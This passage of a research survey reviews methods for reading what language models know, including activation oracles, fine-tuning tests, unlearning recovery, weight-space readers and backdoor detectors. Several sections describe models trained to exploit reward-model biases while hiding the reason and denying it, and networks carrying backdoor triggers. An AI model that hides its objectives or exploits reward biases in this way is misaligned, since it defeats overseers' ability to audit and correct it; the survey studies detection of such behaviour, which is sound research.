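The results also depended on the layer. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% halfway through the network and 41% three quarters of the way through. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the known secrets. Someone looking for an unknown secret couldn't choose the layer this way directly, though they could practise on models with planted secrets.

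### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An oracle that is right a quarter of the time can still be useful if people know which answers to believe. Torrielli and colleagues asked the four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.53 across the oracles, and Gemma 2 9B answered 100 almost every time.

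Other measures worked better than the stated confidence. The researchers sampled 20 answers to the same question and measured the agreement rate, which is the share of answers that matched the most common one. The agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. On Qwen3-8B, it differed from the actual share of right answers by about 6 percentage points on average, while the stated confidence was off by 58 points. The agreement rate doesn't detect mistakes that the oracle makes consistently, but it doesn't require a list of candidates or any known secrets.

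When the researchers had a list, the probability of the chosen word had an AUROC of at least 0.92 for every oracle. If they kept only the more confident half of the answers, at least nine in ten were right. The oracles therefore contain useful information about their own reliability that doesn't appear in their answers, much like the models they are meant to read.

### Blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model it will later inspect can make it worse. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the hidden words 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained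 on a model hiding the same word.

The 94% can't be compared with the lower rates in the table, because these target models were trained only on the game, without the unrelated chat that makes secrets harder to read. The oracles can still be compared with each other, since they all read the same models.

A linear probe on the oracle's late layers could identify the missing word well above chance, even when the oracle didn't write it. Removing the fine-tuning changes to layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely again. A plausible explanation is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training but were almost never relevant to the answers, so it learned to ignore them.

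This weakens any conclusion based on an oracle's failure to report something. It is also a reason to use a reader trained on the original model alongside one trained on the suspect model, since a difference between their answers could reveal a blind spot.

### What came from the weights

Much of the information in verbalisers' descriptions comes from the prompt, or from knowledge that the target and the verbaliser share. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations sometimes named the coding benchmark SWE-bench when the model was working on problems from it. Opus 4.6 may have recognised the benchmark, or the verbaliser may have recognised it from a description of the problem. The secret-word results are different because the word is only in the target's weights.

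Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on biographies of invented people with shuffled attributes. An oracle trained on the original model received activations from a model that had learned the biographies, for a prompt containing only a person's name. Accuracy averaged about 14% for open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the oracle had never learned about these people, this is further evidence that oracles can use activations to read facts stored in the target's weights. The rates may be low because the target doesn't retrieve details such as someone's favourite food when it processes only their name. Asking was again the better way to get these facts, since the open target models answered over 80% of direct questions about the biographies correctly.

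The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is more striking but harder to interpret. Its target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, while hiding the reason. An AI agent then had to find out why it behaved this way. The paper reports that agents given the verbaliser's descriptions but not the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

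Some descriptions named the Oxford study even when the prompt had nothing to do with it, and the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned about the study too. Researchers could test whether the verbaliser was the source by feeding it activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the descriptions still mentioned the study, the information would be coming from the verbaliser. Either way, the agent learned something true about the altered model, but the descriptions would show what that model represented at the time only if the information came from its activations.

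An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, a behaviour nobody had planted on purpose. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt gave any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They then found such examples in the data. This shows that a verbaliser can help uncover what a model learned in training, though here it was a habit rather than a fact about the world.

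None of these results shows a verbaliser recovering an ordinary fact from pre-training that the target's own answers leave out. This is hard to test because the verbaliser is usually a copy of the target and has learned the same facts. Using a different model as the verbaliser would avoid the overlap, but when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got at most 20% right on any of the six tests. They suggest using facts that appeared after the verbaliser's training data ends. Researchers could use an early version of a model as the verbaliser and a later version, trained on newer text, as the target. They would look for new facts that the later version fails to give under a wide range of prompts, then check whether the early version can read those facts from the later version's activations.

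## Whether fine-tuning uncovers knowledge or teaches it

Fine-tuning needs no separate reader, because the model itself gives the answers. But if a model answers medical questions better after training on a few hundred examples, the examples may have helped it use what it learned in pre-training, or they may have taught it some medicine. The view that fine-tuning elicits existing knowledge depends on the first explanation usually being right.

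### Testing facts that the training can't reveal

To test whether fine-tuning uncovers knowledge or teaches it, researchers can train a model on some facts and test it on others that nobody could infer from them. Birthdays work well because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help anyone guess a stranger's. If training on half of a list of birthdays improves the model's answers about the other half, the model must already have stored something about those birthdays.

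Counting bits gives a second check. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, so 100 labels carry at most 100 bits. Suppose that after training on them, a model's accuracy on 1,000 unseen yes-or-no facts rises from 50% to 90%. If the facts are independent and both answers are equally likely, someone who knows nothing lacks 1 bit per fact. Someone who has the model's answers, and knows that 90% of them are right, still lacks

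−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits per fact.

The answers therefore carry about 0.531 bits per fact, or 531 bits in total, which is more than the labels can have supplied. Even if all 100 bits in the labels had described the test answers as efficiently as possible, accuracy would have reached only about 68%. A model could easily store the rest, since even the full 531 bits would take only about 270 weights at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

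The count works even if the training facts give some hints about the test facts, but it covers only the labels, so it misses any information that the training questions supply by mentioning other facts. An improvement on unseen facts shows that the model had stored them, but the model may also have stored facts on which it doesn't improve.

### Stored but out of reach

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li produced a clear case of such a failure. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose every detail at random except the place of work, which followed from the employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

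With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly and learned to answer the training questions. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people not covered by those training questions. It did best on birth dates (33%), which came straight after the name. Larger models failed too, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. More variety in the pre-training text helped.

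| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Correct answers about people left out of fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, with different wording in the standard order | 41 |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on one biography per person in the standard order, a probe could predict a person's employer with only about 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the details before it, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person's name. A question contains only the person's name, so it doesn't lead the model to the employer. When the model was trained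 on five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

Training on about 300,000 questions, six for each of 50,000 people, didn't get the model to use what it had stored, which is a problem for the eliciting view. The result doesn't much support the reading view either, because probes on the name alone did badly in the same models. Completion did work. The model could correctly continue a biography when given its start, much as the models that Calderon and colleagues tested could complete facts in their original context.

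The failure may be less common in models trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead didn't have this effect. The web contains many versions of famous people's lives, so a model may learn from them to attach facts to names, including the names of obscure people. This may not help with facts that appear in an unusual format.

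The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pre-training, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, even with one biography per person. When the questions were held back until fine-tuning, the model had already learned a way of storing the facts.

### Facts that survive attempts to remove them

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used the same kind of split to study methods meant to make a model forget chosen facts. A model that stops giving an answer may still store it. They count a fact as removed only if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the weights would be predictably different had it been founded in 1949, they still contain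 information about the date.

One of their sets of facts covered major events of the 20th century and the years they happened. They divided the questions into five groups of 157, applied each forgetting method to all five, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the retrained model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, this rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact, so these methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them.

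The conclusion depends on the facts being independent. Counting bits wouldn't have been enough to support it, because the training answers can hold more information than the test answers. With four options per question, the 628 training answers carry up to 1,256 bits and the 157 test answers carry at most 314. Deeb and Roger checked independence for a set of invented birthdays by retraining a model that had never learned them. Its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that difference may come from their choosing the training settings that gave the best test score. The same check would be hard to run for the historical events, because any useful language model has been trained on text about the 20th century.

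Guessing also raises the recovery rate. If the original model gets 80% right, a model that has lost everything still gets 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. This matters for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. For two of the three removal methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pre-training does, and that these are easier to reverse, but they tested only one set of facts taught this way.

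They also tried the test on facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining might still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different part of the network.

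### An unnamed city

The split-facts test would give the wrong answer if a model could work out the test facts from its training examples. Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that models can do this even when the clues are spread over thousands of examples. They gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, code names such as City 50337. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction from these places to known cities at least 2,000 km away. No example revealed what a code name stood for.

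Each model trained on 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per city. When asked what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out their reasoning. They gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had probably identified the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the answer when asked.

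The models learned that City 50337 was Paris from the distances used in fine-tuning, since they could not have learned it in pre-training. But the geography they needed to interpret those distances must have come from pre-training, as must their knowledge of Parisian food. Answering a single question can therefore require both something learned in fine-tuning and knowledge the model already had. The transformer trained on planetary orbits failed to find Newton's law at a similar step, but its pre-training included no physics textbooks.

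The models can also combine many pieces of weak evidence. In another task, they learned from single coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities that the models gave to the two options correctly sorted 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 by which coin they had seen. The models did poorly on more complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so later models may find more of these connections.

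Researchers shouldn't assume that facts about real subjects are independent just because they look unrelated. A model trained on the side effects of 100 drugs might infer those of another drug from its chemical family. Invented facts avoid this problem, but extracting them has no practical use. For real facts, the most convincing result would be a large improvement after training on very few labels, because those labels would contain too few bits to account for the improvement on their own.

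### What happens when the facts are new

To study deliberate teaching, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples whose answers were new to the model (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). The models learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to give false answers to other questions increased in proportion.

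Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use these facts more efficiently. The result supports that view for ordinary amounts of fine-tuning. But the models eventually learned the new facts, so an improvement after long fine-tuning could come from better use of facts the model already had or from learning new ones.

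*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from later research for why learning new facts can make a model hallucinate. One is that the model responds to questions it can't answer by imitating the answers it gave to unfamiliar questions in training. The other is that learning a new fact makes the model more likely to repeat the answer in unrelated contexts. A model that learns an obscure company is based in Leeds may start to place other companies there.

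When fine-tuning a model to draw out its knowledge, the safest examples are those it already knows, but researchers can't easily identify these in a subject they don't understand. An expert who supplies answers that are correct but new to the model may make it less reliable on everything else.

### Students that do better than their teachers

Labels can also be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and a group at OpenAI studied a version of Cotra's sandwiching that replaces the laypeople with a small model. The small model labels a set of examples, and the researchers fine-tune a larger model on these labels, including the mistakes. They measure the result by

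performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80% (invented numbers), the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

A student may do better than its teacher because it already understood the task and the labels only showed it which task to do, or because training averaged out the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher makes random mistakes on 40% of examples, a student with no prior knowledge can still learn a simple rule from enough of them and apply it without the mistakes. Training a student from random weights on the same labels would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging. Averaging doesn't help with mistakes that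 follow a pattern, such as a popular myth, so improvement on those would be better evidence of stored knowledge.

Eventually the student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a student can do and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and the goal used in training. It recommends against training the student for too long, because the student will then fit the teacher's errors. Some commenters on Cotra's proposal had similar worries about when to stop training.

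### Reinforcement learning and the base model

The largest argument about whether fine-tuning uncovers abilities or teaches them is now about reasoning. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, using problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or code with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Thinking helps models recall stored facts, but it is less clear whether this training gives them new ways to reason.

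*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as passed if at least one of k attempts is correct. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will usually fail at k = 1, but has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of passing at k = 256.

Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the base version of a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in one maths benchmark than the trained version. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions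 more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and had reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. Of 25 school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 and the trained model for 23. They found a similar pattern for code, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

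But pass@k gives the base model credit for solutions it can't pick out on its own. Choosing the right one from 256 attempts can take up to 8 bits of information, which come from the checking program. Reinforcement learning puts some of this information into the weights, so the model gets the problem right without a checker. Whether that counts as teaching depends on what people mean by knowing how to solve a problem. The trained models' lower pass rates at large k don't prove that training removed anything from the weights, since it may only have made some solutions too unlikely to appear in a few hundred attempts.

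Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same result for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, it changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average. They explain this by the way a common training method scores attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + a tiny constant)

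Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As long as every attempt at a problem fails, the model can get better at it only through what it learns from other problems.

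To get around this, Cai and colleagues gave the models a few worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they chose 10 problems that a model could barely solve and 10 that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on solutions written by a teacher. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

The result shows that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but it doesn't clearly contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a stronger teacher's solutions can add new reasoning. A written solution also gives the model far more information than a reward based only on whether its answer is right. Two of the three test sets were annual contests with only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to a contest's score. Cai and colleagues cite other research in which longer and more carefully controlled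 reinforcement learning did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that training on a larger scale might go further.

### Random changes to the weights

In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola adapted models without training them in the usual sense. They made many copies of a model, changed each copy's weights at random, kept the copies that did best on a task, and had those copies vote on the answers. For large models, this was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods. In small models, useful changes were so rare that finding them took something like ordinary training.

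The random changes contain no information about the task, so any task information this method adds must come from choosing which copies to keep. Keeping the best 10 of 1,024 copies (numbers chosen for illustration) adds at most about 78 bits. If that is enough to make a general model good at mathematics, nearly everything it needs must already have been in the pretrained weights.

This supports the eliciting view more directly than the pass@k results do, but only if the chosen copies really improved at mathematics. If they mainly got better at giving answers in the expected format, the bits would have uncovered very little mathematical knowledge. Voting can also raise accuracy when no single copy has improved. Applying the method to unseen facts would be a good version of the split-facts test, because neither problem arises as easily there.

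### Training a model to report on itself

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to reveal something a model had learned to conceal. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Like the altered Haiku in Anthropic's audit, it had been trained to exploit invented biases and deny doing so. They added a small set of weights that they could switch on after the model had answered. With these weights on, the model reviewed its answer and ended with a verdict of pass or fail.

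Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training reviews. It compared the target's answers under neutral instructions with those under instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, so it had information that someone reading a single answer wouldn't. None of these examples contained the invented biases.

The target never reported exploiting a bias until the extra weights were added, after which it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited one and passed 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama 3.3 flagged only 46.1% of the same biased answers. Another version, whose training had left out every topic related to exploiting biases, flagged 96.3% and passed 95.6%.

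Part of the gap between the two reviewers may come from practice, because the ordinary Llama hadn't been trained to write reviews. Giving it the same training and the same answers to review would show how much of the gap practice explains. The written reviews are stronger evidence that the target already had the knowledge. They often described a particular bias, such as a preference for stating countries' populations in brackets, and many named the fictional Oxford study. Neither appeared in the review training, so the information must have come from the target's own weights. The model could sometimes list several of its biases even with no conversation to review.

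This is a looser version of the split-facts test, and its result supports the view that fine-tuning uncovers knowledge. But developers had introduced the biases by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that what a model learns that way may behave differently from what it learns in pre-training. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of several instructions for the review.

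In tests on smaller models, the method usually worked on kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training, but it rarely caught made-up statistics, the case closest to ordinary facts, unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, training the model to be honest can't uncover the error, because the model has no stored knowledge that the figure is wrong.

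## Reading weights without running the network

Probes, verbalisers and fine-tuning all depend on someone choosing the right inputs, so a backdoor can stay hidden until someone happens to type its trigger. A method that reads the weights directly could in principle avoid this problem, but weights don't come with labels, so the method needs another source for them.

### Multiplying by the vocabulary

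One source of labels is the model's own vocabulary. Researchers had already turned the columns of MLP layers into rankings of words. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar and colleagues extended the idea to the other weight matrices, including those of attention heads. When a head attends to a position, it multiplies the vector there by two matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream. If E is the matrix with one row for each token's vector, then

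M = E W_V W_O Eᵀ

is a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" measures how much attending to "France" raises the score of "Paris". A large value suggests that the head stores a link between the two words, and nobody has to run the model on a sentence to find it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues used this kind of projection to find links between subjects and answers in the weights of single attention heads, but they already knew which subject and answer to look for. Someone who didn't would have to search about 2.5 billion entries for each of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, because M has an entry for every pair of the model's 50,257 tokens. All the entries for one head come from about 131,000 weights, so they can't all vary independently, and many of the large ones may be side effects of others, like the false readings in the pentagon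 of five features.

The projection also leaves out the rest of the network. It uses bare token vectors as the head's input, but by the middle of the network the MLP layers have added a great deal to them. "Space" and "Needle" have separate rows in M, so a fact about the Space Needle that depends on earlier layers combining the two words won't appear in either row.

### Splitting the weights into parts

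Parameter decomposition tries to find the units in which a network stores what it has learned, instead of assuming that they are heads or columns. Braun and colleagues introduced a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes the full set of weights θ as a sum

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each part P has the same shape as the whole network, so one part can extend over several layers. Training looks for parts that add up to the original weights, are simple, and are mostly unnecessary for any given input. If a network had learned both capital cities and addition, the researchers would hope to find a part that matters for questions about capitals and that they could remove during a sum without changing the answer.

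A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), builds the parts from rank-one matrices, the same form as a ROME edit. For each input, a small extra network predicts how much each part matters, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A part with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full, so the output has to be the same with or without it.

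Researchers developed both methods on toy networks whose workings they already knew, so they could check the parts the methods found. Both methods need inputs to identify which parts matter, so they only partly avoid the problem of choosing inputs. But they could let researchers test whether a fact has its own place in the weights, by removing one part of a language model and checking what else the model loses.

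### From a change in the weights to the text behind it

The difference between two versions of a model is easier to read than either version, because everything they share cancels out. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris and another group of colleagues used this to look for the text on which someone had fine-tuned a model. A training step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current text, so the total change is roughly

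θ_after − θ_before ≈ −η × Σ (gradient of the loss on each text)

where η is the step size. Someone who has both versions can calculate the gradient for each document in a large public collection and pick documents whose effects add up to the observed change. Suppose a model had only two weights and they changed by (3, 1). If document A would move them by (2, 0), B by (1, 1) and C by (−1, 2), then A and B together explain the change and C isn't needed.

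Morris and colleagues could find useful documents even when the collection contained none of the real training text. A model trained on the chosen documents did much better than one trained on random documents, though not as well as one trained on the original data. The method therefore finds text that would teach a model much the same thing as the original. This can help identify the subject of secret training, but not necessarily the specific facts taught, because two articles about the same company can have similar gradients and disagree about where its headquarters are.

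### Estimating behaviour without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, instead aims to estimate a network's average behaviour from the structure of its weights. It wants these estimates to be at least as accurate as those obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

A single unit shows why it might be possible to learn about a network's behavior from its weights without running it. Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, where the two inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Its output is then also normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. An output above 25 is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. We can calculate this from the weights and the input distribution, whereas we would typically have to sample millions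 of inputs to see one such output. If the rare event were a catastrophic action by an AI system, testing by sampling might never reveal it.

In a deep network, the inputs to later units are neither normally distributed nor independent. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating quantities as independent by default and correcting the estimate whenever someone finds a reason they aren't. But training works by creating such dependencies, so most of what the network has learned would show up in the corrections.

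ARC's results so far come from networks much simpler than a large language model. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. Their methods beat ordinary sampling, but the most accurate ones used importance sampling, which still runs the model, on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely. ARC has made more progress towards matching sampling on untrained networks with random weights.

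### Networks trained to read networks

Researchers can also train one network to read another's weights. In an early attempt, *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) retrained the last 400,000 weights of an image network to recognise a single class of object, such as one breed of dog. It did this 60,000 times with randomly chosen classes, then trained a transformer to name the class from the new weights.

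Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's behavior. Atkinson therefore added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data, and the reader's top prediction out of 1,000 classes was then correct 71.3% of the time.

The reader did much worse on networks trained to recognise two classes. Its top two guesses included at least one of the classes 28.8% of the time and both 1.4% of the time. Atkinson also reordered units without moving their connections, which should destroy a network's behaviour. The reader still did much better than chance on these networks, so it was partly relying on statistical traces of training rather than on what the network would do.

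Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000 weights. They turned each row of a weight matrix into a token, with a tag showing which matrix it came from, and first trained the larger model to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the tags, it never learned to do the multiplication.

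The next step was to work out a whole MLP block at once, but accuracy stopped at 45%. The block adds its output to the incoming vector, and a classifier that used only the incoming vector got 45.1%, so the reader had apparently learned not to use the weights. Kabra and colleagues then had the reader do one multiplication at a time and used ordinary code for the remaining operations. This reproduced the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy, but it amounted to running the network very slowly.

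For auditing, they trained the reader to answer questions about harmless abnormalities, such as whether a network had dead units, and then tested it on networks with backdoors, which were absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor. They also compared it with a hand-made statistic on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor.

| Kind of backdoor | Hand-made statistic (AUROC) | Weight oracle (AUROC) |
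|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| The same, trained to evade such statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| The same, with a much weaker trace | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The oracle is more useful when nobody knows which kind of attack to expect, but it is still far from practical. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. The oracle detects traces that backdoors tend to leave, but doesn't identify the trigger or what the trigger does. Starting its training from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered its score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73, so learning to calculate what a network does didn't help much in spotting what was wrong with it.

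### Readers of weight changes

This approach feeds every row to the reader, and full language models have far too many weights for that. Goel and colleagues avoided the problem in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) with diff interpretation tuning. They fine-tuned many copies of a model, each in a known way, and used these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. With the adapter added, a newly altered copy describes how it has changed. In small trials, these copies could report hidden behaviours and summarise new knowledge. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, object that such methods work only in narrow, purpose-built domains and readily produce made-up descriptions of changes that carry no information.

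Chen and colleagues trained a single reader instead, starting from Qwen3-14B. For each of thousands of facts and behaviours, they fine-tuned a temporary copy of the original model and kept only the change in its weights, Δ. They then added Δ to the Reader's weights θ_R and trained the Reader to lower

−log p(description | question, θ_R + Δ)

The question could be, for example, "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced". It did not depend on the fact, so it gave no clue to the subject. A quarter of the training examples used no change or a random one, and the correct answer for those was that nothing new could be read.

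This runs a network, but on a question with no content, so researchers still don't have to guess what the model might know. The Reader did poorly on unseen changes. Even when it wrote 100 descriptions of each change, another language model judged at least one to be right for only 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. A person who didn't already know the fact couldn't tell which of the 100 descriptions to believe. Some behaviours may also be common enough to turn up in 100 guesses by chance. Researchers could check this by giving the Reader the wrong change and counting how often it still succeeded.

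The Reader's probabilities contain information about the change that is usually too weak to appear in the descriptions it writes. Its average loss on the correct description was 0.1255 nats per token lower with the right change added than with another change of the same type. That difference makes a correct 20-token description about 12 times as likely.

Chen and colleagues could also use it to steer the original model. They calculated which weights to remove to bring the model closer to a description of safer behaviour. The original model refused 57.9% of harmful requests. Removing 0.5% of the rows this way raised that share to 64.1%, and aiming for fewer refusals instead lowered it to 55.4%.

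Chen and colleagues kept only facts that the model could answer questions about after fine-tuning but not before. Someone who knew what to ask could have got these facts by asking the fine-tuned model. Reading the change has an advantage over asking only when nobody knows what to ask, and a 2% success rate is hardest to use in that case.

### Showing raw weights to a general-purpose model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT claimed that the latest language models can read weights without any special training. In their report, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the weights of small networks as plain text and asked what the networks did. Kundu (2026) lists the results in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Astra named the game that each of four networks had learned to play and the shape that each of three image generators drew. It also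 examined the middle layers of three models trained to predict text one character at a time, and in both attempts it correctly named the language each had learned (Python, Japanese in Roman letters, and English).

Astra failed on a larger language model when it had only the weights. Shown two versions of Gemma 3 270M, one of them sycophantic, it picked the wrong one in all four attempts. Random guessing would do that one time in 16, so the result suggests that Astra couldn't tell the versions apart, rather than that it had read the difference backwards. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on prompts it wrote, it was right about all three pairs it examined.

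The report also covers writing and editing weights. In its best-known result, an edit raised a small Qwen model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That result relied on running the model many times, so it isn't evidence about reading weights alone.

Most tests in the original report had one to four attempts, and Kundu found no controls for lucky guesses. Other researchers published follow-up tests the same month. These are recent preprints, and some results come from single runs, but together they show fairly clearly what makes the task easier.

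### Labels on the inputs

In the original game experiment, the prompt explained what each input represented, such as the player or a moving object. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) points out that the first layer's weights also correspond directly to squares on the board. A reader can therefore see which objects matter and where before analyzing the later layers.

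In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment during a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they were using the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three new games of their own. Astra worked out where things were on the board, which a person could also see from a simple heatmap of the first layer. But it mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what, and often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit.

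Kundu trained networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which, unlike a board, have no spatial layout. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man. According to its explanations, it identified Breakout by finding the bytes with the largest weights, then recalling from published lists that byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. For Ms. Pac-Man, its explanations show that it found the important bytes but didn't remember a list that matched them.

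The weights showed which inputs mattered, but Claude relied on its memory to interpret them. This is similar to how the verbalisers get a country's name from an activation and then fill in the currency from their own knowledge.

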